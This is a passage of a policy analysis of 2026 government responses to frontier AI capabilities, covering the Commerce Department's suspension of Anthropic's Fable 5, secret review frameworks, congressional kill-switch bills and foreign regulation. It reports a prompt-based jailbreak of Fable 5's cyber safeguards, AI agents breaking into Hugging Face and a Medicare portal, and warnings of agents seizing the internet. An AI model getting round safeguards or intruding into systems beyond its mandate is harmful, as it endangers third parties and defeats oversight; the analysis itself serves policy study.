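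Critics raised several objections. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the government a role in choosing trusted partners could let it punish companies it was quarrelling with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres carry out the assessments instead, because they don't depend on developers for money. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks a voluntary review could become a requirement in practice, because a company that stays out while its competitors take part may look irresponsible.

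### The export directive of June 12

A week after the order, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, including automated classifiers that blocked dangerous cyber requests. Both versions used the same underlying model, so it was the safeguards that kept ordinary users from Mythos 5's abilities.

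Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get information useful for cyberattacks out of Fable 5. It isn't clear whether the government had asked for these tests. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

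Anthropic disputed the reason for the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood the trigger to be a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

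Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the technique did not make attackers more capable than they already were with existing tools, and the directive was a response to a false alarm.

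The results come from the company with the most to gain from them. Officials also had reason to worry about even a small gap in the safeguards, since a larger one would give the public the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a broad way around the safeguards eventually, but the government published no evidence that anyone had.

In a brief explanation after the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

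The legal basis was new. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised publicly since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

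The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than the old one, which affects programmers and security staff.

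Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. The June 2 order had left much the same measures voluntary.

Brad Carson, president of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary cases, but he thought this decision had not followed a clear process that applied equally to every company. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool because they are meant for goods and information that cross borders, and these models' weights never left the United States.

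The episode suggests that governments can act quickly. The Commerce Department restricted a commercial product three days after its release, without waiting for an attack. But it had no agreed standard for deciding when to act. The NSA's threshold would not have supplied one even if it had been ready, because the threshold measures how capable a model is, and officials in June needed to know how badly a model's safeguards must fail before they should withdraw the model.

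Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A technique that let any user take over many kinds of network with one prompt would score high on at least three of the four. Governments could decide in advance how to respond to a given score, as they could with a capability threshold.

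### A framework the public can't read

The order had left the details of voluntary testing to a framework due on August 1. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on August 3 officials said they had met the deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order required secrecy for the cyber tests but not for the framework. When asked about this, a White House official said the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

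Axios' *Scoop* (2026) nevertheless reported some of the contents on August 4. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

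Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that companies still had no settled answers on whom to contact, who would review their models or which models counted. One source summarised the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Officials had let companies read the final text at a meeting but not photograph it, so the companies were partly relying on memory.

Keeping the tests secret is useful, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worried the NSA most. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies outside the briefings wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew little about. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the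 framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that keeping it secret helps the large companies that have seen it.

Secrecy could also make later demonstrations less effective. Mythos Preview became a political issue because Anthropic published what it had found, and the UN report on Iraq's chemical attacks was effective partly because it was public. If the NSA finds an equally dangerous ability in another model and tells only the developer, legislators and voters may never learn that the model crossed the threshold.

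Exempting open models leaves a larger gap, because nobody can recall published weights. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to act on these models, but the framework covers only models that the government could still restrict after release.

### The July attack and the bills in Congress

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents used an unreleased model. A review of models shortly before release would probably have come too late to prevent this attack, because the danger arose during testing.

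The incident prompted legislators to act quickly. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Much of the FRONTIER Act predated the incident. Saxena traces it to a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on June 4, two days after Trump's order. They then split the draft into separate bills, because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees.

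As Kingdon's theory would predict, a crisis drew attention to a problem, and legislators already had a proposal to attach to it. But the June draft isn't evidence that Congress was acting before any demonstration, because it appeared eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The White House had also been asking Congress since March for a single national standard to replace state laws, so some of the pressure for a federal bill had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

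Anthropic offered Congress a third proposal, which became public on October 16. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it. All three proposals would let the government stop a model, but under different conditions.

| Proposal | Models or developers covered | When the government could intervene | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers training models above 10²⁶ operations | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary |
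| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | After a reported incident outside structured testing | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting others |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

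The Kill Switch Act would not cover the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the bill covers only systems offered to other people. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test of an unreleased model. This is evidence against the claim that governments legislate for the last disaster, though it is not reassuring.

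The FRONTIER Act is broader and would require large developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews. These duties depend on a developer's size and the scale of its training runs, so most would apply before a model had shown any dangerous ability. Anthropic's draft also covers several dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control. The claim that governments respond only to the danger they have just seen therefore fits the June order much better than the bills in Congress.

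Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the June directive. Commerce would be the only department that could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both proposals use the word "imminent", which could make waiting a legal requirement. Suppose a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus in eight months. The harm is foreseeable as soon as the test ends, but a company's lawyers could argue that it won't be imminent until someone has nearly finished the work. With a capability threshold, the test result alone would be enough. A judge could avoid the problem by ruling that the harm becomes imminent when the model is released, but defining the term in the bill would be safer.

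The imminence requirement would also usefully prevent officials from using either power merely because a model was capable or its developer was unpopular. Anthropic had reason to care about this limit after June.

### September's warnings and what Congress has passed

In September the heads of the leading AI companies asked to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12. According to CNA, he feared that groups of AI agents might seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk said they agreed the same day.

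Amodei wanted the companies to coordinate and asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so they could discuss safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a proposed class action in which subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making the subscriptions less valuable. Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit shows why companies may need a government's help to restrain themselves voluntarily.

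Trump rejected the warnings on September 14, calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. His question reflects the suspicion of hidden motives in Gailmard and Patty's model. An expert's warning is weak evidence if the expert might profit from it. But the warning should be more believable if the resulting rules would cost the expert money, unless they would cost competitors even more.

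House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. On September 16, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo, said Congress was waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. The House recessed until after the November elections.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The House Science Committee had approved eleven bills from the June package in July, mostly on matters such as research, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans still hoped to pass Obernolte's AI legislation before the new Congress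 met on January 3. The version it describes would give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

A demonstration has therefore not been enough to produce a federal law, though it may be too early to call this a failure. In the six older cases where a rule followed a demonstration, governments took a median of about eight and a half months to make the rule. Eight months had passed since the Mythos announcement, and four and a half since the Hugging Face disclosure. But AI is improving much faster than those older technologies did. At the pace METR estimated in November, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would more than quadruple in eight months.

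States could act under laws they already had. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can punish one company and deter others, but it comes after the harm and doesn't establish which capabilities should make developers stop.

### Responses in other countries

The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so the EU didn't need a new law when the July attack became known. Having such a law in place is the main advantage of regulating early. The Act doesn't name the abilities that should stop a release, but it gives the European Commission information and powers that the American government could get only by improvising.

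Britain has relied mainly on testing. Its AI Security Institute, among other bodies, tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain therefore has the means to detect a dangerous capability, but no law setting out what developers must do about one.

Australia waited for an incident. In 2024 it proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it dropped the idea and chose to rely on existing laws. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September. By November it was planning tighter rules, according to the Australian publication Information Age. The prime minister had described the direct effects as minor, so even an incident that does little damage can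 change a government's position.

China has required security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023, well before the attacks of 2026. Much of their purpose was to control what chatbots say about politics, so they are weak evidence that the government foresaw dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Two months earlier, Chinese state media had scorned Amodei's proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's objection that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

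### Lobbying, elections, rivalry and the quarrel with Anthropic

Lobbying helps explain why SB 1047 failed, but it explains American policy in 2026 less well. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing on the day Trump signed a voluntary order, and Altman said in September that he would welcome consistent federal requirements. If the administration had simply followed the largest developers' wishes, the order would probably have been stricter. Companies do have strong views on which rules they get. The technology industry's main trade group has campaigned for a federal standard that would replace state laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. Congress is stuck partly because it disagrees about who should regulate AI, and testing models would not settle that disagreement.

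The elections affected the timing. The House had only one week in September to act before its break, and in November Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about hacking. The winners disagree about procedure, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

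Rivalry with China appears throughout the American record. The June order aims at "global AI dominance", and Liccardo says rivalry is the argument he hears against safety rules. Tan's model predicts that countries will keep racing after a warning unless what they stand to gain changes, and so far the United States has kept racing. But rivalry can also lead to restrictions. The June directive was based partly on the risk that foreign intelligence services would use the models, and Amodei called for slowing China's progress in his essay. The fear of losing to China seems to discourage rules that bind American developers more than it discourages rules that keep foreigners from using their models.

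The dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the June directive hard to interpret. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A few months later, the Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's models, although the company said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

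Other facts suggest a real security concern. The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious wish to damage it. The department lifted the controls in 18 days, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. On June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, so officials were not putting pressure on Anthropic alone. Both motives may have played a part, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, because the letter gave no details of the danger and the government has not published the standard it now uses to judge other companies' models.
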